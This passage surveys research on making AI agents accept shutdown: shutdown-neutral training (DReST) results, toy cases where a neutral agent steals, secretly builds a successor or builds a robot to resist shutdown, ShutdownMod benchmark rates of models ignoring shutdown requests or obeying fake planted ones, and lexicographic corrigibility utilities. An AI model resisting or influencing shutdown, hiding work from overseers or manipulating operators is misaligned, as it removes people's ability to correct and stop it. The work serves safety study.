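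### Paying to influence shutdown

These tests show whether agents satisfy POST when they can choose a trajectory length with certainty. None of them involves resisting shutdown. The argument for safety also needs a step from POST to Neutrality, which means that the agent never gives anything up to change the probabilities of different trajectory lengths.

Thornley and colleagues give another reason to expect this step, besides the oddity of paying for something one doesn't prefer. Suppose a customer chooses freely between vanilla and chocolate on half of her visits and has to spin a wheel on the other half. She could pay to raise the chance of vanilla on the wheel from 0.5 to 0.7, or she could pay nothing and choose vanilla 70% of the time instead of 50% when she chooses freely. Either way, she gets vanilla on 60% of her visits, so the payment is a waste. They prove more generally that any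 agent that pays for such shifts has a better policy available. The argument applies less directly to an agent that rarely gets to choose its lifespan freely, since it would have few chances to make the free adjustment.

Cullen and colleagues tested the step in both versions. In an example from the first version, the model could either accept the existing shutdown probabilities or influence a human overseer.

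| Option | Early shutdown | Late shutdown | Expected coins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't influence | 21 coins, probability 0.9 | 46 coins, probability 0.1 | 23.5 |
| Influence | 8 coins, probability 0.25 | 30 coins, probability 0.75 | 24.5 |

Influencing the overseer yields more coins on average but fewer at each length. An ordinary maximizer would therefore do it, but a neutral agent would not. The model trained with the ordinary reward influenced the overseer in 91% of 100 prompts, and the DReST model did so in 47%.

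A rate of 47% is hard to interpret because a model that had learned to answer at random whenever a prompt mentioned shutdown would score about the same. The prompt also stated that influencing the overseer gave a higher expected value, which may have encouraged both models to do it.

The revised version uses 500 prompts of this kind and gives a clearer result. Again, influencing shutdown raises the expected score but lowers the score at each length.

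| Model | Mean probability of influencing shutdown | Prompts where influencing was the likeliest answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before DReST | 0.62 | 59% |
| Qwen, after DReST | 0.30 | 1% |
| Llama, before DReST | 0.42 | 53% |
| Llama, after DReST | 0.23 | 0% |

Greater randomness can't explain these changes, because it would have moved the probabilities toward 0.5. Qwen's fell from above 0.5 to well below it, and Llama's started below 0.5 and fell further. The models had trained only on choices between guaranteed trajectories, so some of what they learned carried over to choices between lotteries.

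However, neither model satisfies Neutrality under the behavioral definition of preference. A neutral agent would always choose not to influence shutdown, and a model that makes that choice 70% of the time still lacks a preference. How much this matters depends on how developers use the model. If it always gives its most likely answer, it will almost never influence shutdown on prompts like these. If it samples answers according to their probabilities, as chatbots often do, Qwen will influence shutdown in about 30% of cases and Llama in about 23%.

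Cullen and colleagues added control prompts to check what the models had learned. When influencing shutdown gave a better score at every length, Qwen favored it, as a neutral agent should. When it made no difference to those scores, Qwen was close to indifferent, and when it made them worse, Qwen weakly avoided it. Llama was reluctant to influence shutdown even when doing so gave a better score at every length, so it seems to have learned something closer to an aversion to interfering with shutdown. That aversion may be safer in some situations, but it isn't the preference the theory describes, and the theory doesn't predict how it would generalize.

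### From toy settings to capable agents

In all these tests, the designers listed the options, and in the tests on influencing shutdown they also stated the probabilities. Outside the tests, a capable agent would have to find its own ways of resisting shutdown, and estimate what it would have to give up for each and how each would change its lifespan. The experiments can't show whether an agent that spends thousands of steps on a task would apply the same pattern of choice to steps that affect its lifespan only indirectly.

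Training such an agent with DReST would also be harder. Developers would have to repeat the same situation many times without giving the agent any clue about which repetition it was in. This is easy with a gridworld or a fixed prompt, but harder with an agent that keeps notes, works on real websites or remembers earlier conversations, since any record of its previous choices could let it follow a schedule.

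Thornley and colleagues acknowledge that training might fail to make a capable agent neutral for the same reasons it might fail to give the agent the right goals. If so, neutrality would be a poor safeguard against bad goals. They expect neutrality to be easier to instill than the right goals, because developers can observe how long a trajectory lasted and lacking a preference between lengths is simpler than wanting what people want. Cullen and colleagues plan to test this by comparing how well POST and other conditions carry over to new situations.

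Later training is a further risk, because developers often continue to train an agent after teaching it a particular behavior. An ordinary reward gives the agent no incentive to keep choosing randomly between trajectory lengths. If longer trajectories earn more, the agent gets the most reward by choosing them every time. It could then satisfy POST after one stage of training and prefer longer trajectories after the next, so developers would have to keep using DReST or test for NEUTRALITY again before deployment.

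## What does an agent lose by ignoring how long it will run?

A neutral agent, which has no preference about how long it runs, gives up whatever it could have achieved by running longer. Thorstad argues that this makes such agents perform badly, and gives the example of a gridworld similar to those Cullen and colleagues used to train neutral agents. The game has two coins and lasts two timesteps, or five if the agent presses a button. Only the longer game leaves time to collect both coins. An ordinary reward maximizer learns to press the button, but a neutral agent chooses randomly between the two lengths, so it misses a coin about half the time.

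The loss grows without limit as coins are added to the longer game. If the short game offers 1 coin and the long one offers n, an agent that picks each length half the time averages (n + 1)/2 coins. With 101 coins in the long game, it loses an average of 50 per game. The loss is always less than half of what the agent could have collected, but only because there are two lengths. If there were ten lengths and only the longest offered many coins, an agent that chose evenly would collect about a tenth of them on average. The USEFULNESS measure doesn't capture this loss, because it compares the agent only with the best policy for the length it has chosen.

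Outside the gridworld, the agent chooses between lotteries over trajectory lengths, and the loss can be larger. Suppose a short trajectory is worth 1 coin and a long one 1,000. Pressing the button costs a coin at either length but raises the probability of the long trajectory from 0.01 to 0.99. A neutral agent never pays to shift these probabilities, so it doesn't press the button and expects about 11 coins instead of the 989 it could have expected by pressing.

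Suppose a coding agent has two hours for a job and discovers that the job needs five. A good assistant would ask for more time, but an agent that is neutral about how long it runs wouldn't spend even a minute on the request if a longer run were all it could gain. Its developers would have to train it to value asking for its own sake, or let people decide how much time to give the job.

### The tax-dodger and the driver

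Thorstad compares the neutral agent to someone with a bad argument for not paying taxes. He reasons that he will be better off with the money whether or not he goes to jail, so he shouldn't pay. The argument ignores that paying makes jail less likely. In the same way, a neutral agent does what is best for each possible lifespan and ignores the effect of its actions on how long it lives.

Thornley's reply to the windshield case, which he takes from the philosopher James Joyce, also applies here. Like the driver who won't pay for protection, the tax-dodger acts against his preferences, since he would rather be free without the money than in jail with it, but the neutral agent has no preference between a short trajectory and a long one.

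This reply successfully defends the agent's consistency. But the agent's user may have preferences where the agent has gaps. If she wants coins, she prefers a long game with 1,000 of them to a short game with 1. For her, this is the windshield case, and she has left the decision to an agent that lacks the relevant preference. Showing that the agent's preferences are consistent doesn't answer Thorstad's complaint, which is about how well the agent does its job.

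### Shutdown stops being a deterrent

Thornley accepts that an agent loses something by ignoring how long it will run, and gives an example that is arguably more worrying than Thorstad's. An agent that earns money for its user can either work for $1 or steal $2. If it works, it will probably keep running and earn another $100. If it steals, people will probably shut it down before it can earn the $100.

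| Option | Shut down early | Runs longer | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | $1, probability 0.01 | $101, probability 0.99 | $100 |
| Steal | $2, probability 0.99 | $102, probability 0.01 | $3 |

However long the agent runs, stealing brings in a dollar more than working, so the neutral agent steals. An agent that maximized the user's expected bank balance would work instead.

Thornley replies that any imperfectly aligned agent will sometimes do things people dislike, and that this one at least lets them shut it down afterwards. They can then retrain it to care about the law. If theft lowers the first payoff from $2 to nothing, working is better at both lengths, so the agent works. He thinks developers could remove the bad effects of recklessness through repeated rounds of this retraining.

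This seems right for harms that people can notice and undo. But an ordinary maximizer that wants to keep running already has a reason to avoid anything that would make people switch it off, including things nobody thought to list. A neutral agent lacks that reason, so retraining has to give it a separate one for each of those things, and each reason has to outweigh what the agent stands to gain. A penalty worth $1.50 would stop it from stealing the extra dollar, but not from stealing a thousand dollars.

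A neutral robot won't give up utility to run longer, but it doesn't have to be reckless with its own body. Thornley defines shutdown as the receipt of a particular signal, so being wrecked by a car doesn't count. The wrecked robot's trajectory continues, but it achieves nothing. Suppose the signal will come at the fifth timestep whatever the robot does. Crossing a busy road at once gives it an even chance of a utility of 4 or 0, while waiting for a gap gives it 3 for certain. The trajectories are the same length either way, so the robot compares an expected utility of 2 with 3 and waits.

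A narrow definition of shutdown preserves more of the agent's usefulness, but it leaves people with fewer ways to stop the agent without it resisting. For example, the robot will treat being unplugged without receiving a signal as another kind of damage, and it may give something up to prevent it.

### Investing for the future

A critic of an earlier version of the proposal worried that these agents would be severely limited because they wouldn't invest. Neutrality alone doesn't determine whether they invest, but an agent that follows Neutrality+ can make long-term investments.

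How well the agent invests depends on how its designers scale the utilities. Suppose it can take $1 now or $1.50 at the next timestep, and will shut down in between with probability 0.01. Investing has the higher expected value, at about $1.49. But if a dollar counts equally whether the run is short or long, taking the money now scores 1 + 1 = 2 and investing scores 0 + 1.5 = 1.5, so the agent underinvests. Designers can correct this by weighting the short and long runs by their probabilities, 0.01 and 0.99.

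The weights then stay fixed when circumstances change. Suppose the user announces that she will almost certainly switch the agent off tonight, so the probability of early shutdown rises to 0.99. The agent understands the announcement, but its rule doesn't use the probability, so it still invests. It passes up a dollar for an investment that is now worth 1.5 cents on average.

Thornley criticizes rival proposals by Stuart Armstrong and Koen Holtman on similar grounds. Their agents act as if shutdown will never happen, so they make long-term investments even when they will very likely be shut down first. A neutral agent makes the same mistake whenever the real probabilities of shutdown are far from the ones its designers had in mind. The user can avoid this by asking for the money tonight, provided the agent has learned to prefer doing what she asks, however long it runs.

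### Conditions that almost never hold

The same critic objected that a neutral agent has to give weight to extremely unlikely situations. The agent evaluates each action on the assumption that it will survive for a given time, even if the action makes survival almost impossible. An outcome with a probability of one in a million can therefore count as much as one that is nearly certain.

In the critic's example, a paperclip agent wants to build a successor that will carry on after it. Building in the open takes less effort, but people will probably notice and shut the agent down before it finishes. If they do, it makes 10 paperclips, or 9 if it put some effort into secrecy. If it finishes, a secret successor makes 100 paperclips, while a known one makes only 50 because people fight it. With equal weight on both cases, secrecy scores 109 and openness 60. So the agent hides its work even though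 it doesn't care whether people shut it down, because their knowledge would hurt the successor in the unlikely case where they let it finish.

Thornley argues that surviving after acting openly would suggest to the agent that people are willing to let it pursue its goals. If people tolerated the successor too, it might make 100 paperclips or more, and acting openly would be the better choice. The critic replied that it is very unclear why people would have failed to act in such a strange situation. They might have approved, or they might have been distracted or powerless. Training can do little to settle the agent's expectations here, because the situation would practically never occur in training. The critic offered the example as a worst case, but it does show that a neutral agent can have a reason to deceive people that has nothing to do with its own survival.

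An agent that ignores how likely it is to run for different lengths of time can also have a reason to arrange protection against shutdown in advance. In a case that Thornley adapts from Soares and colleagues, the agent is waiting for a coin toss. If the first result comes up, it will run for three timesteps and end up with $2. If the second comes up, it will probably shut down after two timesteps with $2, but it could run for three and end up with $5. Before the toss, it can build a robot that will resist shutdown on its behalf if the second result comes up. Thornley's numbers are as follows.

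| Option | 2 timesteps, $2 | 3 timesteps, $2 | 3 timesteps, $5 | Average at 3 timesteps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Don't build | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | $2.50 |
| Build | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | $3.33 |

The robot raises the average for runs of three timesteps and doesn't change it for runs of two, so the neutral agent builds it. Once the coin has landed, the agent would no longer sacrifice anything to resist, because resisting would only change how long it lives. The robot is useful only because the agent builds it before knowing the result.

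Thornley expects the cost of such arrangements to discourage them. If the robot costs $1, the averages with the robot fall to $1 and $2.33, and the agent doesn't build it. With equal scales, the agent would still build a robot that cost less than about 42 cents. He adds that the agent would choose the cheapest way of building one, which would probably be easy to spot. That is reasonable for most machines, but a few lines of code may be both cheap and hard to find.

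### Is there a cheaper way to get agents to stop?

Thorstad calls the performance lost to a safety measure a safety tax. Whether neutrality is worth its safety tax depends partly on what else would make agents stop.

He suggests that a request to shut down could give an agent a reason to comply, since people wouldn't normally ask without cause. Suppose an agent expects a utility of 10 from continuing and 0 from stopping. After a request to shut down, it believes that continuing has a 2% chance of causing a disaster worth −1,000. Continuing is now worth 9.8 − 20 = −10.2, so the agent prefers to stop. It does what people ask without giving up any of its preferences about its lifespan.

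This works only for agents that care about avoiding the disaster. Thornley's paperclip agent wouldn't, and neutrality is meant as a further safeguard in case developers end up with an agent like that. Thorstad answers that an imperfectly aligned agent need not be so indifferent to people that it would cause a catastrophe after an emphatic warning. He gives the example of his dog, which doesn't always do what he wants but won't eat him. So the two disagree mainly about how badly training is likely to go wrong.

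### How often current models resist

In Schlatter and colleagues' experiment with the shutdown script and the math problems, the wording of the instruction mattered a great deal. Among the models, Grok 4 most often resisted despite an instruction to comply. Thorstad reports that it still resisted in 67% of cases when the instruction added that shutdown should go ahead even if it interrupted the task. The rate fell to 2% when the instruction gave shutdown priority over literally everything else.

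Two explanations ended the resistance in DeepMind's follow-up. One was that complying just meant asking for the next problem as before, and the other was that a more capable system was going to replace the models. An agent that wanted to survive would have had good reason to resist after hearing the second explanation. It seems more likely that the models had been unsure which of two instructions to follow.

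All this concerns one artificial task. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, including Thornley, 2026) can turn any record of an agent at work into a test. It cuts the record off at some point, inserts a shutdown request, and has a model continue from there. The model can stop, postpone, refuse, or first check a signature that shows whether the request comes from the authorized operator.

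They tested seven models on 50 tasks from each of three collections. In SWE-bench Verified, agents repair software; in Terminal-Bench 2, they work from a command line; and SWE-chat contains real conversations between developers and coding agents. Each model received six different requests at each of ten points in every task, for a total of 63,000 tests. The models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat.

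Biyani and colleagues had earlier run a smaller set of tests without the signature check. They also hid fake shutdown requests in files and query results that the models read while working. The models were supposed to ignore these and keep working. The table gives the percentage of genuine requests that each model disobeyed and the number of fake ones it obeyed.

| Model | SWE-bench, with check | SWE-bench, no check | Terminal-Bench, with check | Terminal-Bench, no check | Fake requests obeyed |
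|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9 | 8.7 | 11.7 | 47.5 | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6 | 16.0 | 8.5 | 6.7 | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3 | 11.0 | 3.9 | 29.1 | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6 | 6.7 | 1.1 | 4.0 | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 7.3 | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 3.7 | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.1 | 3.7 | 0.0 | 23.0 | 1 of 32 |

The fake requests help explain the high rates without a check. Fable 5 ignored 23% of genuine requests on Terminal-Bench, but it also ignored all but one of the fakes. Gemini obeyed nearly every genuine request and most of the fake ones. A model that can't tell who is asking has to risk either ignoring genuine requests or obeying fake ones, and a signature lets it avoid both errors. Neutrality wouldn't help, because the problem is what the model believes about the request.

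Some of the remaining resistance looks like the kind that neutrality addresses. On SWE-chat, 61% of the non-compliant responses came after the model had checked the signature and found it valid. In about a quarter of all non-compliant responses there, the model put the task first, and in another 8% it said the work was nearly finished. On SWE-bench, after a budget warning that told it to stop at once, Kimi wrote "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". These stated reasons may not be the real ones, and in about half of the non-compliant responses on SWE-bench, the model gave no reason.

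Models may also behave better when they recognize a test. Biyani and colleagues had two other language models estimate how likely each transcript was to come from an evaluation. The average estimate was 0.95 for SWE-bench and 0.98 for Terminal-Bench, but only 0.79 for SWE-chat, close to the 0.81 for transcripts from real use. The low rate of resistance on SWE-chat is therefore harder to attribute to models recognizing a test.

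For coding agents like these, clear instructions and a signature mostly solve the problem, with less effort than training for neutrality would take. But the tests begin when the request arrives. Biyani and colleagues point out that an agent that manipulated its operator into never making the request would count as fully compliant. The models also got their goals from their prompts, whereas the paperclip agent acquired its bad goal in training. Testing the case for neutrality would require giving agents a chance to influence whether the request is ever sent, in a setting where doing so would hurt their performance on the task. It would also require including agents that researchers have deliberately trained to have bad goals.

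## Can an agent give one goal absolute priority over another?

A neutral agent has no preference about how long it runs, so it doesn't resist shutdown. A designer could instead make the agent rank obedience above everything else it wants. Its preferences would then be lexicographic, so its task would affect its choice only between equally obedient options.

### A list of utilities in order

Lexicographic preferences violate the continuity axiom of expected utility theory. In 1954 Melvin Hausner showed that if an agent's preferences still satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence, an ordered list of utility functions can represent them in place of a single one. The agent compares options by the first function, then by the second if they tie, and so on, as a dictionary orders words by their first letter, then their second.

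For example, the warehouse robot's trip might end in a fast delivery, a slow delivery or an injury to a worker. Its first utility function gives −1 to an injury and 0 to either delivery. Its second gives 1 to a fast delivery and 0 to the others. A guaranteed slow delivery has expected utilities (0, 0). An aisle that leads to a fast delivery with probability 0.999 and an injury with probability 0.001 has expected utilities (−0.001, 0.999). The robot prefers the slow delivery because 0 is more than −0.001, regardless of the second utilities.

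Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel (1989), in *An Overview of Lexicographic Choice Under Uncertainty*, describe a similar investor, who minimizes the probability of ruin and maximizes expected wealth only among equally safe gambles. They also sketch a proof of the theorem, which finds the functions one at a time. The first function never ranks a lottery below one the agent likes less, but it may rank two lotteries equally when the agent prefers one of them. The second function breaks some of these ties, and the process continues until none remain. With n possible outcomes, it takes at most n − 1 functions.

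The agent's ranking determines these functions less precisely than it would determine a single utility function. We can add any multiple of the first function to the second without changing the ranking, because the second matters only when options tie on the first. If we add 500 times the first, the risky aisle has utilities (−0.001, 0.499) instead of (−0.001, 0.999), and the robot makes all the same choices. There is therefore no answer to how many fast deliveries an injury is worth.

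Ranking two criteria lexicographically can also satisfy the independence axiom when combining them into one score would violate it. An agent that scores lotteries by their mean minus their variance violates independence. Nakamura (2000), in *Lexicographic Quasilinear Utility*, gives the example of someone who maximizes the mean and uses the variance only to break ties, and this person's preferences satisfy it. The variance is the average square minus the square of the average, so when two lotteries have the same mean, the one with the lower variance also has the lower average square. The average square is an expected value, so its negative can serve as the second utility.

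### Lexicographic rewards

Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, extend Hausner's theorem to agents that act over many steps. Their agent observes events instead of rewards and has preferences between lotteries over sequences of events. Besides Hausner's three axioms, they assume memorylessness, the condition on past events that Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh used for ordinary rewards. (After some events, the agent may be indifferent between all futures.) The utility of an event e followed by a sequence τ is then

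u(e·τ) = r(e) + Γ(e)·u(τ).

This has the same form as the formula for ordinary rewards, except that u and r are lists of numbers and the multiplier Γ(e) is a matrix. The matrix lets the first utility of the future affect the second utility of the whole sequence, but the second utility of the future never affects the first utility of the whole sequence.

The theorem's conclusion that the list is finite requires a further assumption. For example, an agent that wants to stop as early as possible could compare lotteries first by the probability of stopping at once, then by the probability of stopping after one event, then after two, and so on. This agent satisfies all four axioms, since putting the same event in front of two lotteries only delays everything by one event. But stopping at once is infinitely more important to it than stopping after one event, which is infinitely more important than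 stopping after two, and so on, so no finite list is long enough. Blume and colleagues point out that Hausner's theorem needs an extra axiom to keep the list finite when there are infinitely many outcomes, and Peter Fishburn supplied one in 1971.

The problem doesn't arise in the case that matters most for safety, where two numbers are enough. Shakerinava and colleagues assume that there is an unsafe outcome so bad that any chance of it makes a lottery worse than every safe lottery, an axiom they call Safety First. They also assume that continuity holds among safe lotteries. The agent then prefers the lottery with the higher probability of staying safe, and if the probabilities are equal, it prefers the one with the higher expected utility if it stays safe. An unsafe outcome has utilities (−1, 0), and a safe one has utilities (0, u′), where u′ is an ordinary utility.

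Over several steps, this becomes

u(e·τ) = (u₁(τ), (1 + u₁(τ))·r(e) + γ(e)·u₂(τ))

for any event e that doesn't end the sequence. The factor 1 + u₁(τ) is the probability that the rest of the sequence is safe. Suppose the robot earns 5 now, then stays safe with probability 0.9 and earns another 10 if it does. With no discounting, the utilities of the rest are (−0.1, 9), and those of the whole are (−0.1, 4.5 + 9) = (−0.1, 13.5). The 5 counts for only 4.5 because an injury later would cancel it.

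Shakerinava and colleagues illustrate this behavior with a small map on which leaving certain cells has a 0.1 probability of causing a safety failure. In one of these cells, the agent turns away from a high reward because the other direction is safer. In another, both directions are equally dangerous, so it goes toward the reward.

They also prove that giving up continuity doesn't make the best policies more complicated. As in an ordinary Markov decision process, some deterministic policy that depends only on the current state is optimal from every starting state. In each state, the agent picks the action whose list of expected utilities ranks highest lexicographically.

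The proof assumes that the agent discounts every goal, including the first. But in the two-number formula, the multiplier on safety is exactly 1, so the theorem as stated doesn't cover the case that motivates the paper. If safety were discounted by a factor of 0.9 per step, the robot would prefer a 12% risk of injury two steps from now to a 10% risk now, because the later risk would count as 0.12 × 0.81 ≈ 9.7%. A better solution is to limit the number of steps, since the agent can then plan backward from the last one without discounting. With this limit, the best policy also depends on how many steps are left.

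### A large weight instead of a strict priority

A designer might hope to get the same behavior from an ordinary reward function by making the penalty for a safety failure very large. The agent would maximize

expected task gain − W × probability of a safety failure.

Suppose an agent assigns failure a penalty W of 1,000,000 and can gain 1 by taking a one-in-ten-million risk of failure. The expected penalty is 0.1, so the agent takes the risk. A lexicographic agent that puts avoiding failure first would refuse, even if the gain were a billion.

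In any single finite Markov decision process with a limited number of steps, however, a large enough W does produce a lexicographically optimal policy. There are only finitely many deterministic policies. Let d be the difference between the lowest failure probability among them and the next lowest, and let G be the difference between the highest and lowest expected task gains. If W is greater than G/d, a policy that isn't among the safest incurs an extra penalty of at least W·d, which is more than it could possibly gain. The agent therefore chooses one of the safest policies. These all have the same penalty, so it picks the one with the highest task gain. Randomizing doesn't help, because the score of a randomized policy is an average of the scores of deterministic ones. (If every policy is equally safe, any W works.)

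For example, suppose one route has a failure probability of 0.001 and a gain of 10, and another has a failure probability of 0.0012 and a gain of 60. The gains differ by 50 and the failure probabilities by 0.0002, so W has to be greater than 250,000.

No single penalty W works for every process. For any W the designer picks, the agent could face a choice between doing nothing and gaining 1 with a failure probability of 1/(2W). The expected penalty is 0.5, which is less than the gain, so the agent takes the risk. If W is 1,000,000, the agent accepts a one in two million chance of failure to gain 1.

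Even in a single environment, there may be no W that reproduces the lexicographic agent's choice if the range of options is continuous. Suppose the robot can choose its speed, and it gains √x by accepting an injury risk of x. The score √x − Wx is highest when x = 1/(4W²), which is above zero for every W. With a W of 1,000,000, the robot accepts a risk of about one in four trillion. The risk approaches zero as W grows, but the lexicographic agent chooses a risk of exactly zero.

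Lexicographic preferences therefore don't reduce to reward maximization by representation. A reward function can pick out the right policy in a known, finite task, and Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that a simpler scalar reward may be enough when the environment is known and fixed. But no reward function correctly ranks every lottery over the same outcomes. For any finite W, a reward maximizer prefers a gain of 1 with a small enough chance of an injury to a sure gain of 0, while the lexicographic robot prefers the sure gain of 0. Reward maximizers do come closer to the lexicographic agent as W grows, but reduction in a limit would require the lexicographic agent to come closer to a reward maximizer, and it has no parameter that would make it do so.

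With a strict priority, the designer doesn't have to know G and d in advance, which matters for an agent that will face tasks nobody has listed. The agent still has to estimate risks. If it learns by trial and error, it would typically need about ten million attempts to see a one-in-ten-million failure. Until then it might treat the risk as zero, whichever kind of preferences it had.

### Putting deference first

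In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) proposes an agent with five goals that he describes as lexicographic. In order of priority, they are deferring to people, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding large or irreversible effects, and doing the task. In the simplest version, the agent can act at once, propose an action and wait for approval, or turn itself off. If it waits, a human either lets it act or turns it off.

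Nayebi adds up the goals with finite, decreasing weights, α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + … + α₅U₅. The agent's priorities therefore aren't strict, and it maximizes the expected value of a single number. By contrast, *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) gives a shutdown instruction strict priority over the task.

Finite weights nevertheless give Nayebi the result he wants in the one-round game. He proves that the agent always waits for approval, tells the truth and has as little impact as possible if

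- α₁ > α₃ + α₄/2 + Bα₅,
- α₃ > α₄/2 + Bα₅,
- α₄ > (2B/c)α₅.

Here B is the largest absolute value of the task utility, and c is the smallest penalty for having any impact. For instance, if B is 1 and c is 0.1, the weights 34, 23, 22, 21 and 1 satisfy all three conditions.

Such small weights are enough because the task utility is bounded and the deference score depends only on the agent's own move. The score is 1 for waiting and −1 for acting at once or turning itself off. The agent either waits or doesn't, so it can't accept a slightly higher chance of disobedience in exchange for a large task gain. If some option had a 1% chance of leading it to act without approval, the expected deference score would fall by 0.02, and the weighted score by only 34 × 0.02 = 0.68. A task gain of up to 2 could outweigh that.

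The third condition depends on the environment in the same way as the weight W. W had to exceed G/d, and 2B/c is a similar ratio, the largest possible difference in task utility divided by the smallest possible difference in impact. If the smallest impact penalty were 0.0001 instead of 0.1, the weight on avoiding impact would have to be more than 20,000 times the weight on the task.

Nayebi also gives an upper bound on the probability of failure when the agent has learned its goals imperfectly. With the weights above, total utility can reach 101 in magnitude. If the agent's estimate of it is off by 0.01, the bound is about 44%, even if the agent plans perfectly. Wider gaps between the weights would lower this bound.

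The guarantee is much harder to obtain over many rounds, because disobeying once may improve every later round. Nayebi's proof requires the advantage of complying in one round to exceed a bound on everything that could change afterwards. He notes that raising the weight on deference can't achieve this when the discount factor γ is 1/2 or more.

His full set of conditions is stricter. If x is the bound on later rounds, they require α₃ and α₄ to be greater than x, and α₁ to be greater than 2x. Since α₂ is greater than α₃, it also exceeds x, so the four weights add up to more than 5x. But x is at least 2γ/(1 − γ) times that sum, so γ/(1 − γ) must be less than 1/10, which means γ must be less than 1/11. The agent must therefore care less than 1/11 as much about the next round as about the present one.

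For larger discount factors, Nayebi suggests capping the size of rewards (clipping), but a uniform cap doesn't solve the problem. If no reward can exceed M in size, complying can be worth at most 2M more than disobeying in one round. The bound on the difference over later rounds is 2Mγ/(1 − γ), which is at least 2M once γ reaches 1/2.

The problem could affect the agent's behavior, not only the proof. Suppose the operator is about to switch the agent off, the agent could prevent this by acting once without approval, and an agent that has been shut down no longer earns a deference score. With γ at 0.99, scoring 1 for deference in every later round is worth 99 times as much as scoring 1 now. By disobeying, the agent would lose 2 points of deference and something on the goals with smaller weights, but could gain 99 points of deference. Raising the weight on deference doesn't help, because it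 scales up the gain in deference as well as the loss. Strict priority wouldn't help either, because the conflict is within the first goal. The designer would have to let the agent keep earning the score after an obedient shutdown, or have it care only about deferring in the present round.

### When the first goal never ties

If the first goal is to avoid a harm, exact ties will be rare. Every route through the warehouse has some chance of injuring someone. If one route has a risk of 1.0 in a million and another has a risk of 1.1 in a million, the robot takes the first even if it is ten times slower. It may not deliver anything, since it could guard a slippery floor instead. The second goal would then have no effect on what the robot does, and small errors in the risk estimates would determine its choices.

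*Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (Huemer 2010) raises this objection to moral theories that give some reasons infinitely more weight than others. If the priority applies only when a violation is certain, it will hardly ever matter. If it applies at any probability above zero, it becomes absurdly demanding. If it applies only above some threshold in between, two actions may each be permissible while doing both is not. Suppose the robot may take any trip with an injury risk of at most 0.1%. Two trips with a risk of 0.06% each are both acceptable, but together they have a risk of about 0.12%, which is over the limit.

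One reply is to choose a first goal on which options often tie. Nayebi's deference score is an example, because many different proposals and messages are compatible with waiting for approval. This leaves the agent plenty of room to pursue its task, but the first goal no longer covers the consequences of a move. An agent whose first goal is only that its present move be obedient has no reason to avoid a move that makes it likely to disobey tomorrow, unless another goal provides one.

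The other replies relax the priority itself. They lead to different choices among three routes:

| Route | Risk of injury | Deliveries |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 1 |
| B | 0.8% | 2 |
| C | 1.6% | 3 |

With a strict priority on safety, the robot takes A.

*Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes a method that caps the value of each goal at a threshold. All values above the threshold count as equally good, and the choice between them depends on the next goal. If the robot treats every risk up to 1% as safe enough, it takes B.

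With a threshold, the robot has no reason to be safer than required, so it would take a risk of 1% instead of 0.001% to save a single second. Its preferences also violate independence, as they did with the limit on breakages. The robot prefers B to C, but if a coin toss decides whether it acts or stays idle, C's risk falls to 0.8%, which is below the threshold, and the robot prefers C.

**Slack.** A designer can also set the safety requirement relative to the safest available option. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines a rule that accepts every action whose value for the first goal is within a fixed distance, the slack, of the best, then uses the next goal to choose among them. With a slack of one percentage point, the robot accepts A and B, and takes B. The next goal can still affect the choice when every route is dangerous, whereas under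 a threshold that no route meets, only safety counts.

But the robot's choice between two routes now depends on what else is available. If someone blocks A, then B becomes the safest route, C is within the slack, and the robot takes C. When it has only two routes to choose from, it takes B over A, C over B, and A over C, so its preferences form a cycle.

The slack also accumulates. This method calculates the value of each action as if the agent will do as well as possible on the first goal from then on, but the agent uses its slack again at the next step. With a slack of 0.1 percentage points per decision, a hundred decisions could add 10 percentage points of risk.

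Learning algorithms may need some slack even when the designer wants a strict priority. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) trains an agent on the first goal, then more slowly on the second, while keeping the loss on the first within a small tolerance that shrinks toward zero during training. This method makes the strict priority learnable, but it doesn't answer the objection, because the trained agent still has almost no room to pursue its second goal.

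The robot can instead treat risk as a constraint, maximizing deliveries while keeping its overall risk at or below 1%. The best policy takes route B three quarters of the time and route C one quarter. Its risk is exactly 1%, and it averages 2.25 deliveries, more than any single route within the limit.

A constraint on the whole policy can limit the combined risk of many trips, so it can rule out actions that are acceptable one by one but not together. But it violates both independence and continuity, so the agent loses the simple policies that lexicographic agents keep. As Shakerinava and colleagues explain, the best policy under a constraint may have to randomize, and may depend on where the agent was likely to start. The robot might take more risk in one part of the warehouse because it was unlikely to start there, so the risk adds little to the average. If no policy meets the limit, the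 constraint does not determine what to do, whereas a lexicographic agent still chooses the lowest risk.

A last reply returns to a single reward function, but with bounded gains. In *Deontological decision theory*, Barrington (2022) discusses the view that good consequences can justify a small risk of violating a duty but not a large one. He explains that this is hard to express with a value function because, if some amount of value outweighs a small risk, it seems that a larger amount should outweigh a larger risk.

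That inference fails if the task's value is limited. Suppose the robot's total task utility lies between 0 and 1,000, and W is 1,000,000. The robot then accepts an added risk of 0.05% only for a gain of more than 500, and no gain can justify an added risk of more than 0.1%. It satisfies all four VNM axioms and is an ordinary reward maximizer. Its designer gives up strict priority at small risks and must accept that further deliveries count for little once task utility is near its limit. The limit has to cover the robot's whole working life, because a separate limit for each trip would let it take a small risk on every trip.

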